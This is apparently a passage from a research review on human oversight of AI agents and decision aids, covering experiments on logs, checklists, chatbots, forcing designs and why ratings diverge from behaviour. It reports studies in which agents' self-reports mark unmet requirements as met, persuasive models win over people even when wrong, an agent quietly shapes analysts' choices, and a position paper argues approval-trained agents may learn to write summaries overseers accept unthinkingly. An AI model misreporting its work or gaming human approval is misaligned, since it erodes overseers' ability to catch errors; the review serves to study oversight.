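The second study tested three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the requirements for the answer and any assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the checklist. On average, they also ranked the checklist highest and the flowchart lowest, which matches the order for accuracy.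 But each display came with different tasks, and participants spent longest with the checklist.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence that the answer is correct, because an agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still misread the price. The flowchart showed the plan most clearly but left out much of the detail where such mistakes occur.

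In the last study, the researchers added the checklist to the full log and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants each checked four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log. They had a soft deadline of five minutes per answer. A timer turned red at the deadline, and the researcher gently reminded participants who hadn't noticed.

| Measure | Ordinary log | Log with checklist |
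|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time (seconds) | 233 | 221 |
| Time when catching an error (seconds) | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants praised the checklist and the links and found errors faster with them, but they made only two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the checklist didn't help them catch more errors. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting good answers that people using the ordinary log had rejected.

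The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary log, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, and that doubt could have prompted them to look again or ask a colleague. With the checklist, they were about equally confident in both cases. This comparison rests on 11 wrong acceptances per display, so the true effect could be negligible or very large, or anything in between.

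Green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed. The researchers based them on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick.

Of the experiments described here that used a language model or software agent, only this one set a time limit for each decision. The limit applied to both displays, and the average judgement took less than four minutes, so the study can't show how a deadline affects checking.

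### Asking a chatbot about drone alerts

An overseer could also question a chatbot about the parts that matter instead of reading a long log. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues tested this with 57 people who had some experience with AI in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026). The participants audited 20 alerts from software that looks for cyberattacks on drones. The software was right about 14 of them.

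One group saw only the software's verdicts. A second had a dashboard with several kinds of explanation, such as which measurements had most influenced a verdict. The third could ask a chatbot, which answered in prose based on the same analyses. Participants answered both before and after using their display. They were reviewing past incidents, and the researchers mention no deadline.

| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
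|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a right first answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Rated quality of explanations | – | 3.90 | 4.10 |
| Rated trust | – | 4.20 | 4.23 |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but neither group did much better than the 70 per cent they would have scored by accepting every verdict. When the software was wrong, people with explanations also gave up right answers far more often.

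The chatbot received slightly higher ratings than the dashboard, and its users were the least likely to stick with a correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that coherent prose made the software's verdicts easier to accept without inspecting the data. This is plausible, but they tested the three groups together instead of comparing the chatbot directly with the dashboard. With 19 people in each group and very large differences between individuals, the gap between 29 and 11 per cent could well be due to chance.

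Experiments on conversation give the idea more support. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models and, in one experiment, human advisers tried to persuade people who disagreed with them. The models succeeded 81 per cent of the time when they were right and 71 per cent when they were wrong, compared with 59 and 34 per cent for the human advisers. The models were more persuasive, and their success depended less on whether they were right.

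### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of today's agents erodes the attention that oversight needs. Theirs is a position paper with no new experiment. The argument has four main steps:

1. Agents ask for approval so often, and produce so much text, that people stop paying close attention.
2. People who leave the work to an agent gradually lose the skills they need to judge it.
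3. Tired or distracted overseers accept an agent's reasons as long as they sound fluent.
4. If developers treat approval as a sign of success when they train agents, the agents may learn to write confident, simplified summaries that people approve without much thought.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that better explanations will be enough, because reading them takes the same attention and judgement that using agents wears down.

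The third step fits much of the evidence. People accepted wrong answers because an agent's process looked reasonable, and they did so more confidently with a neat checklist. But sessions in the log-checking studies lasted only an hour, so a plausible account can mislead people who haven't spent weeks approving an agent's requests, and rest breaks alone wouldn't solve that problem. On the law school questions, people caught more errors with ChatGPT-5's explanations than without them, so fluent prose doesn't always undermine checking.

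These experiments can't test the first two steps, because none of them followed the same overseers for weeks or months. There is some evidence for the first step from people's everyday use of agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the action would do. (Some reports involved both.)

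People who turn off approval requests won't see the explanations that come with them, however good those are. Leaving the requests on can mean hundreds per session, so turning them off may be a deliberate choice to save time as much as a result of fatigue. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how risky it usually is to turn the requests off.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described a similar trade-off. Several said they skipped an agent's reasoning or gave up on it because it took too much time or attention. One felt that following it too closely would turn a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". These are self-reports, but they suggest that reading all of the reasoning can cancel out the benefit of having an agent.

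People can also pay attention to the wrong thing. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents that operate ordinary screens, overseers concentrated on the agent's actions and missed alternatives. Similarly, in the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed, one because the agent had asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. A more alert reader of the log might still have missed the assumption, because a record of an agent's actions can easily leave out what the agent never considered.

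## Designs that make people engage with explanations

When people can accept an AI system's advice without looking at the reasons for it, they often do. Designers have tried to change this by requiring people to do something first, such as give their own answer, or by making explanations quicker to check against the evidence. Researchers need a good test of whether such a design works, and common tests can give conflicting results.

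### Two tests with different favourites

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared two kinds of explanation from a simulated AI that judged whether a plate of food contained more than a certain percentage of fat. One kind showed four photographs of plates that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

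In the first experiment, 183 people did a *proxy task*, a stand-in for the real job, in which they looked at the explanation and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them received the AI's advice with each kind of explanation in turn. The researchers mention no deadline in either experiment.

| Task | Measure | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
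|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI | Trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI | Preferred for future use | 62% | 38% |
| Real decisions | Trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real decisions | Chosen as more helpful | 32% | 68% |
| Real decisions | Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decisions | Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

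People making real decisions preferred the list, but they caught more of the AI's mistakes with the plates. Each question had only two answers, so the last two rows also give d′ and c. With the list, people were worse at telling good advice from bad (d′ of about 0.8, compared with about 1.1 for the plates) and more inclined to agree with the AI (c of −0.5, compared with −0.2). Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly.

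Buçinca and colleagues conclude that neither proxy tasks nor ratings reliably predict how people will do in real decisions. Their results don't quite fit the claim about proxy tasks. Ratings from the proxy task favoured the plates, which were indeed better for catching mistakes. A designer who relied on ratings from the real task would have chosen wrongly.

In a third study in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, 11 people made the same real decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the plates, as most people in the proxy task had. The researchers suspect that thinking aloud made participants pay more attention to the explanations.

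### Deciding first, waiting or asking

A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts a decision and is meant to make someone think instead of following a first impression. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" prompts a doctor to reconsider. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people online.

Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to swap. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and estimated how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the questions, the AI failed to recognise the most important ingredient. The three designs controlled when people saw all this:

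- With *deciding first*, participants gave their own answer, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change it.
- With *waiting*, they saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image.
- With *asking*, they had to press a button to see the suggestion and explanation.

Other participants saw everything at once or had no AI. The researchers mention no deadline. The table covers the first step, picking the ingredient to remove.

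| Measure | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people with no AI. Forcing also didn't improve overall accuracy. The published averages imply that people followed good advice about 72 per cent of the time when they saw it immediately and about 67 per cent of the time with forcing, so the loss on good advice offset most of the gain on bad advice.

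By the same rough calculation, people who saw the advice at once followed good advice 8 points more often than bad advice. With forcing, the gap was 19 points, so besides being more sceptical, people were better at telling good advice from bad.

It isn't clear that they did this by reading the explanations. People could compare the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph to see what was missing, but they wouldn't need the list if they had already spotted the rice. Similarly, the intensive care doctors who named a dose before seeing the AI's recommendation could compare it with their own answer without needing an explanation. The food experiment didn't record whether people read the explanations, and it had no version with forcing but without explanations. The three forcing designs also didn't differ significantly, so the results don't show which one to choose.

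### Did people dislike what worked?

In several earlier experiments, people gave good ratings to explanations that did little to improve their decisions. Here, by contrast, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ones that showed everything at once (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5), even though the forcing designs helped them avoid more of the AI's mistakes.

The dislike was fairly mild. Trust averaged 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without it, and willingness to use the system frequently averaged 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without it. Each difference could be due to chance. People rated the task as almost equally difficult with and without forcing.

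Buçinca and colleagues also report that people who trusted and liked the AI more did worse when it was wrong. They take this as evidence of a trade-off between how acceptable a design is and how well it works. But someone who notices an AI's mistakes has good reason to trust it less, so this correlation could appear even if the designs had no effect on the ratings.

The dislike was clearer among the half of participants with a high *need for cognition*, meaning that they enjoy demanding thinking. Their willingness to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44 with forcing. Buçinca and colleagues worry that these people also benefited most, which would widen the gap between them and everyone else. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their success on the complete decision from 2 to 11 per cent, compared with a rise from 3 to 6 per cent in the other half. But on the first step, the two halves had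 similar gains, of 21 and 17 points respectively.

### Forcing that failed, and a plan to check

Forcing designs don't always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They worked especially poorly for people low in need for cognition.

The kind of thinking a design prompts may also matter. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for office tasks. A plan describes what the AI intends to do, which is not quite an explanation of why. The experiment ran in mid-2025 with no stated deadline for each task. Before judging the draft, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind each step of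 the plan, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

People who examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who considered a changed step accepted the most. But participants rated the changed-step exercise as more helpful. Ratings of cognitive load didn't differ significantly between the groups.

Ghosh and colleagues say that examining assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, but in the direct comparisons it did better only than the other exercise, not than no exercise. Their more detailed statistical model contradicts the raw results in two ways. The assumptions group has the lowest accuracy in the model but the highest in the raw results, and people are more accurate on faulty drafts in the model but less accurate on them in the raw results. If the researchers had accidentally swapped the codes for accurate and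 inaccurate answers, both contradictions would disappear, and the model would then show an advantage for examining assumptions even over no exercise.

### Marking charts before a Mars landing

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tried to make people engage with the evidence instead of the AI's reasons. In each of two experiments, 90 people decided whether a probe should attempt a landing on Mars. They had no time limit, and the AI was simulated.

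Some participants first saw the landing conditions (satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry), and some of those participants also had to answer a question about each condition. Everyone then saw six charts of the proposed trajectory, and half had to mark every chart "Good", "Bad" or "Maybe". All participants then made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and decided again.

In the first experiment, the AI was always right. People who had seen the conditions mostly agreed with it on 80 to 95 per cent of their initial decisions, compared with 60 to 85 per cent for those who hadn't. The researchers treat this agreement as a rough measure of situation awareness. In the second experiment, the AI was right only 60 per cent of the time, and people who had seen the conditions were less likely to end up agreeing with its mistakes.

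Marking the charts had no significant effect on decisions in either experiment, though with about 15 people in each group, a modest benefit is possible. People who had to mark them tended to report more mental demand and frustration. Seeing the conditions also took more effort, but it did help.

That help may have had little to do with engagement. The unreliable AI failed in certain weather, and people who never saw the weather couldn't spot the pattern. The researchers also don't report a separate comparison between people who answered questions about the conditions and people who only looked at them. The experiments are good evidence for showing operators the facts the AI used, but not for quizzing operators on those facts.

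### Explanations that point back to an X-ray

An explanation can also tell people where to look. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 56 medical students and doctors, who each judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The researchers wrote the AI's advice beforehand and made it wrong for six images. They mention no deadline.

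Half of the participants had a "View evidence" button. It opened a card naming a region of the X-ray to check and what to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung. The card gave no further verdict and no confidence score.

| When the AI was wrong | No button | Button |
|---|---|---|
| Looks back and forth between advice and X-ray | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Time looking at the X-ray (seconds) | 4.26 | 5.12 |
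| Correct rejections | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The first two differences are statistically clear. People with the button compared the advice with the image more, and the increase was larger when the AI was wrong. They also spent longer on the X-ray, but not a larger share of their time.

The evidence that this led to better decisions is weak. The groups differed by roughly nine correct rejections, with 168 cases in each group, and Han and colleagues don't treat the difference as evidence of better diagnosis. Looking back and forth may be a sign of checking or of uncertainty. The group with the button happened to include more students (15 of 28, compared with 11 of 28 in the other group), who may have needed to look more often.

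The researchers recorded opening the card and zooming in on the image as a single measure, so the data don't show how often people used the card. Some of the people who looked harder may only have zoomed in.

### What a deadline would leave of these designs

An operator with ten seconds to decide can't use a design that imposes a 30-second wait. Asking the operator to decide before seeing the AI's advice is more plausible, but it also takes time. Swaroop and colleagues tested this using puzzles about aliens, with timers on the screen. People who answered first over-relied on the advice less than people who saw it from the start, but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. They also had extra time to reconsider, which a strict deadline wouldn't allow.

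*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in medical emergencies, reaches the opposite conclusion from the same puzzles. It suggests that showing the advice first may be better when time is short, because doing so was faster and about as accurate. That seems right if every mistake is equally serious. If accepting a dangerous recommendation is much worse than a short delay, the extra 14 seconds may be worthwhile, provided the operator has them.

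Asking takes only a click, but the vehicle controllers who could ask for a fuller display rejected no more bad advice than those who got it automatically. The X-ray card looks easier to fit into urgent work. People seem to have taken about eight seconds per decision with the button and under seven without it, based on the number of looks divided by the published rate per second. Like the highlighted path in the hard mazes, a pointer to the right spot can make checking quicker instead of making acceptance slower, as forcing designs do.

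Direct evidence is scarce. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) found that time pressure worsened the effects of bad advice. It left to future research the question of whether methods for reducing such biases still work when people are rushed.

### Explanations that adapt to workload

A system could also ask for effort only when people can give it. Buçinca and colleagues suggested in 2021 that designers use forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting the explanation itself. Sensors would track an operator's brain activity, heart and eyes, and software would estimate the operator's workload, stress, emotion and trust. Explanations would last two or three seconds under high load,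 and the system could offer more detail once the load fell.

This proposal has not been tested in an experiment. Fernando and colleagues cite two works for the length of explanations, and one of them, the Minecraft experiment, never measured how long players spent reading. A useful reason could be short enough to read in two or three seconds, like the short warnings that helped the convoy operators. But one of the proposed messages to a stressed drone operator, "Clear path detected. High certainty," gives the operator nothing to check.

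The proposal also aims to raise trust and lower workload, which isn't the same as helping people catch errors. One of its rules is to assume trust is low whenever workload is high, but a very busy operator may be accepting everything the system recommends.

Measuring workload quickly enough looks possible, at least in a laboratory. *Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load* (2026) studied 29 people answering questions on a screen and identified body and mouse signals that respond to difficulty and time pressure within 20 seconds. A ten-second decision could still be over before the system adjusts anything.

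*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) had already tested a simpler version without sensors. Online participants searched 15 buildings per mission as fast as they could, though without a deadline. Before each building, a simulated robot that was right 70 per cent of the time said whether gunmen were inside and recommended light or heavy armour. Searching took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds.

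The robot could show just its recommendation, add a bar with its danger reading, or also add seven thermal images from inside the building. Akash and colleagues used data from 196 people to build a model that estimated trust from whether a person agreed with the robot, and workload from how long the person took to respond. The adaptive system then chose the display that should give the best result on this scale:

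result = ζ × decision score + (1 − ζ) × speed score

A higher ζ (zeta) puts more weight on good decisions. The researchers tried three values with 197 new participants.

Among the fixed displays, thermal images led to the best decisions and the slowest responses. All three adaptive versions fell between the fullest and simplest displays on both measures. With ζ at 0.91, for example, people made better decisions than with the danger bar alone, but took longer. The adaptive system therefore let designers choose a compromise between speed and accuracy, but it didn't beat the fixed displays on both measures.

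Explanations could save little time in this task. Gunmen were in half of the buildings, so someone who always followed the robot would lose an average of eight seconds per building, and someone who never made a mistake would lose five. For someone who would otherwise always follow the robot, even perfect explanations could therefore save only three seconds per building, minus the time spent looking at them.

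The estimate of trust is also doubtful. In the model, people in the "high trust" state agree with the robot 98 per cent of the time, and people in the "low trust" state almost never do. A single disagreement lowers the estimated chance of high trust from its initial 87 per cent to about 13 per cent. The estimate is therefore close to a record of whether the person agreed last time, so it measures reliance rather than trust.

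The model's estimate of workload has a similar problem. The model treats any response slower than about 1.2 seconds as more likely to come from someone under high workload. An operator carefully studying the thermal images would therefore be classed as overloaded, and the system might respond by showing less information.

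## Why ratings and behaviour come apart: the rival accounts

People sometimes praise explanations that they seldom consult. Suppose the vehicle operator opens the explanation for 4 of 100 recommendations, then rates the explanations 6 out of 7 for usefulness. At least four accounts fit this:

- *Over-trust*: the operator thinks the agent is more reliable than it is, and sees little point in checking it.
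- *Cognitive load*: the operator would like to read more explanations but has no attention to spare.
- *Standby value*: the operator rarely needs an explanation but finds it very useful on those occasions, so the rating and the low count are both accurate.
- *Measurement*: the rating reflects something other than usefulness, such as politeness, or the click count is a poor record of use.

More than one of these accounts can be true of the same operator, and each calls for a different response from the designer. Publishing the agent's error rate, for example, might correct over-trust but would not help an operator who has no time to read.

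### Over-trust and complacency

The best-known theory of why people stop checking machines comes from Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which covers research on older automation, such as aircraft systems, not AI explanations. *Complacency* here means monitoring an automated system too little to notice when it fails.

The theory is mainly about attention. A person with several tasks attends to the ones that seem to need it. Automation that has worked well doesn't seem to need attention, so the person looks at it less often, or looks without taking much in. Reliable automation seldom fails, so this neglect usually has no bad consequences, which encourages more of it. Noticing a failure can reverse the process.

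If over-trust explains the operator's four clicks, the operator should overestimate the agent's reliability. Operators with the highest estimates should open the fewest explanations, and learning the true error rate should make them open more. To explain the high rating as well, we have to assume that people who think well of an agent also think well of its explanations.

Few experiments have tested these predictions, because most measure how much people trust a system, not how often they think it is wrong. The closest evidence comes from the vehicle experiment in which people knew the aid's reliability in advance. The fuller display helped them reject bad advice only when the aid was less reliable. But checking a reliable aid less can be sensible, so this isn't clear evidence of over-trust. Among the intensive care doctors, general enthusiasm for AI barely predicted who followed the advice.

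The theory also overlaps with the load account. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for people's attention. A complacent operator is therefore also busy, so evidence of complacency doesn't show that a mistaken belief caused it.

### Load, and its effect on trust

If the operator is overloaded, adding work should reduce the number of explanations opened, and removing work should increase it, even if the operator's opinion of the agent stays the same. The operator should also say afterwards that they had no time to read them.

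Some of the American critical care doctors who treated simulated sepsis cases made similar complaints. Sivaraman and colleagues collected 353 written comments from 158 of these doctors. One wrote that working out the AI's reasons could make ordering treatment less efficient. The researchers suggest that the two displays with information about several treatment options burdened doctors more than the single recommendation did, and drew their attention away from the patient. Seven doctors wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the case, and five of these had seen the single recommendation. This is reasonable support for the load account, but it comes from a few comments rather than a measurement of attention.

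Cognitive load may also change trust. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 54 people built a pyramid of ten blocks with a robot arm. In the harder sessions, they worked from camera pictures instead of looking at the blocks directly. Each step had a time limit, and anyone who exceeded it lost the reward for that step. People trusted the robot more when cognitive load was high.

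The robot may have deserved the higher trust, rather than being over-trusted, because participants also earned much more in the high-load sessions. In other tasks, high load has reduced trust, as in a missile-defence game cited by Guo and colleagues. Because lightening an operator's workload may also change their trust, an experimenter needs to measure both.

### An explanation kept in reserve

An explanation can be useful even if nobody reads it, just as a fire extinguisher is useful even if nobody touches it all year. The cost-benefit rule for reading allows for this.

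Suppose the agent gets 10 of 100 recommendations wrong, and four of the wrong ones look odd. The operator clicks to open the explanations for those four, sees the mistakes and rejects the advice. These clicks prevent four accidents, so a rating of 6 out of 7 is fair. But the other six errors look normal, and the operator accepts them all. The standby account can therefore be right about the rating and the clicks even though the operator misses most of the agent's mistakes.

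If this account is correct, people should open explanations mainly when the advice seems suspicious or the case is hard. They should also object to losing the button, or pay to keep it. The vehicle controllers asked for the fuller display more often on missions they found hard. But having the choice didn't help them reject more bad advice, so the display doesn't seem to have protected them much when they needed it.

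### Observations that would separate the accounts

The table lists an observation that could distinguish each pair.

| Accounts | What to observe |
|---|---|
| Over-trust or cognitive load | Take away the operator's other tasks. An overloaded operator will open more explanations. One who over-trusts the agent will still see no need. |
| Over-trust or standby value | Ask how often the agent is wrong. An operator who over-trusts it will give too low a figure. One who keeps explanations in reserve will be roughly right, and will open them where errors are likely. |
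| Over-trust or measurement | Tell operators the true error rate. If they had over-trusted the agent, they will open more explanations. If the measures were at fault, their behaviour need not change. |
| Cognitive load or standby value | Show the same recommendations during a quiet spell. Overloaded operators will open explanations for ordinary cases too. Operators who keep them in reserve will still open few. |
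| Cognitive load or measurement | Keep the workload the same, but repeat the ratings and record reading as well as clicks. If the gap shrinks, measurement was part of the problem. |
| Standby value or measurement | Charge operators to keep a button they rarely press. Those who value it will pay. Those who gave a high rating out of politeness mostly won't. |

The maze experiment came close to the last of these by putting a price on explanations. But its participants were paying for an explanation they were about to see, rather than to have one available in case they needed it.

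### How noise can hide a real relationship

Some gaps between ratings and behaviour may be partly due to measurement noise. Even if people who find explanations more useful do use them more, noise in either measure weakens the observed correlation between ratings and use.

A measure's *reliability* is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people instead of noise. Someone who rates an explanation 4 today might rate it 5 tomorrow, and a doctor's behaviour on three or four patients is a rough guide to what that doctor usually does. The standard formula for the effect of noise is:

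observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of behaviour measure)

For example, if the true correlation were 0.5 and the two measures had reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, researchers would on average observe a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.27.

Small samples make this worse. The eye-tracking experiment had 19 doctors, and in a sample that small a correlation must exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The next table shows how often a study with 19 doctors, or with 86 as in the earlier experiment, would detect a true correlation of 0.5.

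| Measures | Expected correlation | Chance of a significant result, 19 people | Chance of a significant result, 86 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.50 | 59% | Over 99% |
| Reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.27 | 20% | 73% |

With noisy measures, four out of five studies with 19 people would fail to detect the relationship between ratings and behaviour. In the fifth, the observed correlation would be above 0.46, although the average with such measures is 0.27. Researchers would need about 100 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the relationship.

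If 19 people show a correlation of zero, the correlation in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from −0.45 to 0.45. The doctors' null correlations are therefore weak evidence that ratings and behaviour are unrelated, especially in the smaller experiment, but they aren't evidence of a hidden relationship either.

Allowing for noise also doesn't make ratings an adequate substitute for observing what people do. In the same example, a person's rating would correlate at about 0.39 with their real behaviour (0.5 × √0.6) and would account for only about 15 per cent of the differences in behaviour between people. A designer who had only the ratings would often be wrong about who used the explanations.

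Noise also can't easily explain why a group prefers the worse design. When people judged the fat content of meals, most found the list of ingredients more helpful, but they caught more of the AI's mistakes with the photographs of similar plates. Random errors in individual ratings tend to cancel out in an average. Politeness towards the researchers is a shared bias, so it wouldn't cancel out, but it would probably raise the ratings of both designs. A bias can reverse the order only if it favours one design, which might happen if people rate explanations by how easy they are to read.

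Hindsight may also bias ratings. People who have just learned that their decision was right may give the explanation some of the credit, even if it made no difference. Researchers can reduce this bias by collecting ratings before they reveal the answers.

### What clicks and gaze leave out

Behavioural measures can mislead too. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested an AI prototype that gives advice on shift plans. When the advice came with explanations, participants looked significantly more at that part of the screen and significantly less at the shift plan. Yet they accepted about as much of the advice as without explanations, and with about as much confidence. They used the explanations as measured by gaze, but there is no clear sign that the explanations changed their decisions.

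The paper describes a divergence between attitudes and behaviour because participants said they valued the explanations. Four of them linked the explanations to greater trust or willingness to act on the advice. But the questionnaire scores for trust and explanation quality didn't rise significantly either, so the divergence is between some participants' own comments and almost everything else the researchers measured.

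A larger study found that even detailed records of use can be hard to interpret. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested FairAware, a dashboard for checking whether an algorithm that matches people to jobs treats some groups unfairly. FairAware explains measures of fairness rather than the reasons for a single recommendation. The 70 online participants, who were human resources employees and job seekers, spent about 17 minutes on three tasks. The researchers describe no deadline, though some participants reported feeling short of time.

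The researchers logged hovers, clicks and page visits. None of these correlated with cognitive load or understanding, whether measured by a test or by people's own ratings. Verheyden and colleagues point out that people may hover because they are curious or because they are confused. If the curious people understand more than the confused ones, a count that combines their hovers can show no relationship with understanding.

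What people said they found helpful was also an uneven guide:

- Seven people named a diagram of how applicants' characteristics were related as the most helpful part. Only two of them used it for the task it was designed for, and another two misread it in the test.
- Five people said the diagram was hard to interpret but interpreted it correctly.
- The 28 people who named the page of explanations scored no better on the test than everyone else, at 45 per cent.
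- The 22 people who named the home page, which summarised the results, scored 58 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the others.

The last result shows that ratings are sometimes informative. People probably had to understand the summary to find it helpful, but someone can find a page of definitions helpful and still be confused afterwards.

FairAware also raises a problem for the load account. People who reported higher load felt they understood the dashboard less (a correlation of −0.43), on a scale that partly covered its usefulness. Their test scores were not clearly lower. If overload makes people both rate a system lower and read less, ratings and use will fall together, so load won't explain the gap between them.

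The standby account fits this evidence better. Some participants clicked quickly through the tutorial, then went back to the explanations when they got stuck, and people valued being able to do so. However, several of the fast participants were overconfident rather than already familiar with the material, so they were not good judges of when they needed an explanation.

### People also under-report influence

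In self-reports, people overstate usefulness and also leave out things that did influence them. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) asked 300 people online to predict either whether a criminal defendant would reoffend or whether someone had a high income. A third had no AI, a third saw an AI prediction, and a third also saw a simple rule explaining the prediction. The predictions came from older machine-learning models. The researchers mention no deadline, and the typical participant spent about 18 seconds on each judgement.

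The AI's predictions made people more accurate on the income task but not clearly on the reoffending task. Adding an explanation had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people followed the AI. It also didn't noticeably slow them down, so they may have given it little attention.

Afterwards, participants described how they had made their decisions. The table covers the 200 who had AI help.

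| Reported strategy | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the AI | 7 | 9 |
| The data and the AI | 14 | 25 |
| Mainly the data | 46 | 34 |
| Gut feeling, alone or with the data | 8 | 7 |
| Blank or impossible to classify | 25 | 25 |

Of the 150 people whose answers could be classified, only 16 said they had mainly relied on the AI, and 95 didn't mention it. Yet those who didn't mention the AI were about as accurate as those who did. Leaving it out doesn't mean they thought it had no influence, since an open question about strategy invites people to describe the data they looked at.

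Of the 75 people who saw explanations, 34 mentioned the AI in their comments, compared with 21 of the 75 who didn't see them. Alufaisan and colleagues don't test this difference, and it only just passes the usual threshold for significance. If the difference is real, explanations changed what people said about the AI without changing how much they followed it. A researcher with only the comments might have concluded that explanations increased reliance.

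Experts working with current AI agents can be influenced even more strongly. Companies often assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions themselves. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment that tested this assumption, and *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, gives the details. Fifty professional analysts studied whether a programme worked, then recommended expanding or ending it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the programme advised farms in a fictional cooperative, and the analysts spent about an hour on the task with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

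The analysts made four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity. Each decision had two defensible options, and a coin toss determined which one the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the analysts didn't know about the coin toss.

People chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if they had ignored it. They picked a given option 86 per cent of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14 per cent when it didn't, so the coin toss that decided which option the agent favoured changed roughly 72 decisions in every 100.

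When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may have been sincere, since an analyst could draw their own conclusion from results that the agent had already done much to shape. The agent's preference for a particular recommendation had no clear effect on what the analysts recommended, but its preferences on the four earlier decisions predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

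Following the agent was not over-reliance, since neither option was wrong. People also tend to repeat an argument they find convincing without saying where they heard it, so analysts who didn't mention the agent may still have been aware of its influence. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 people had started, which makes the registration a weaker safeguard against choosing a favourable analysis. But such a choice is unlikely to explain an effect as large as 72 points.

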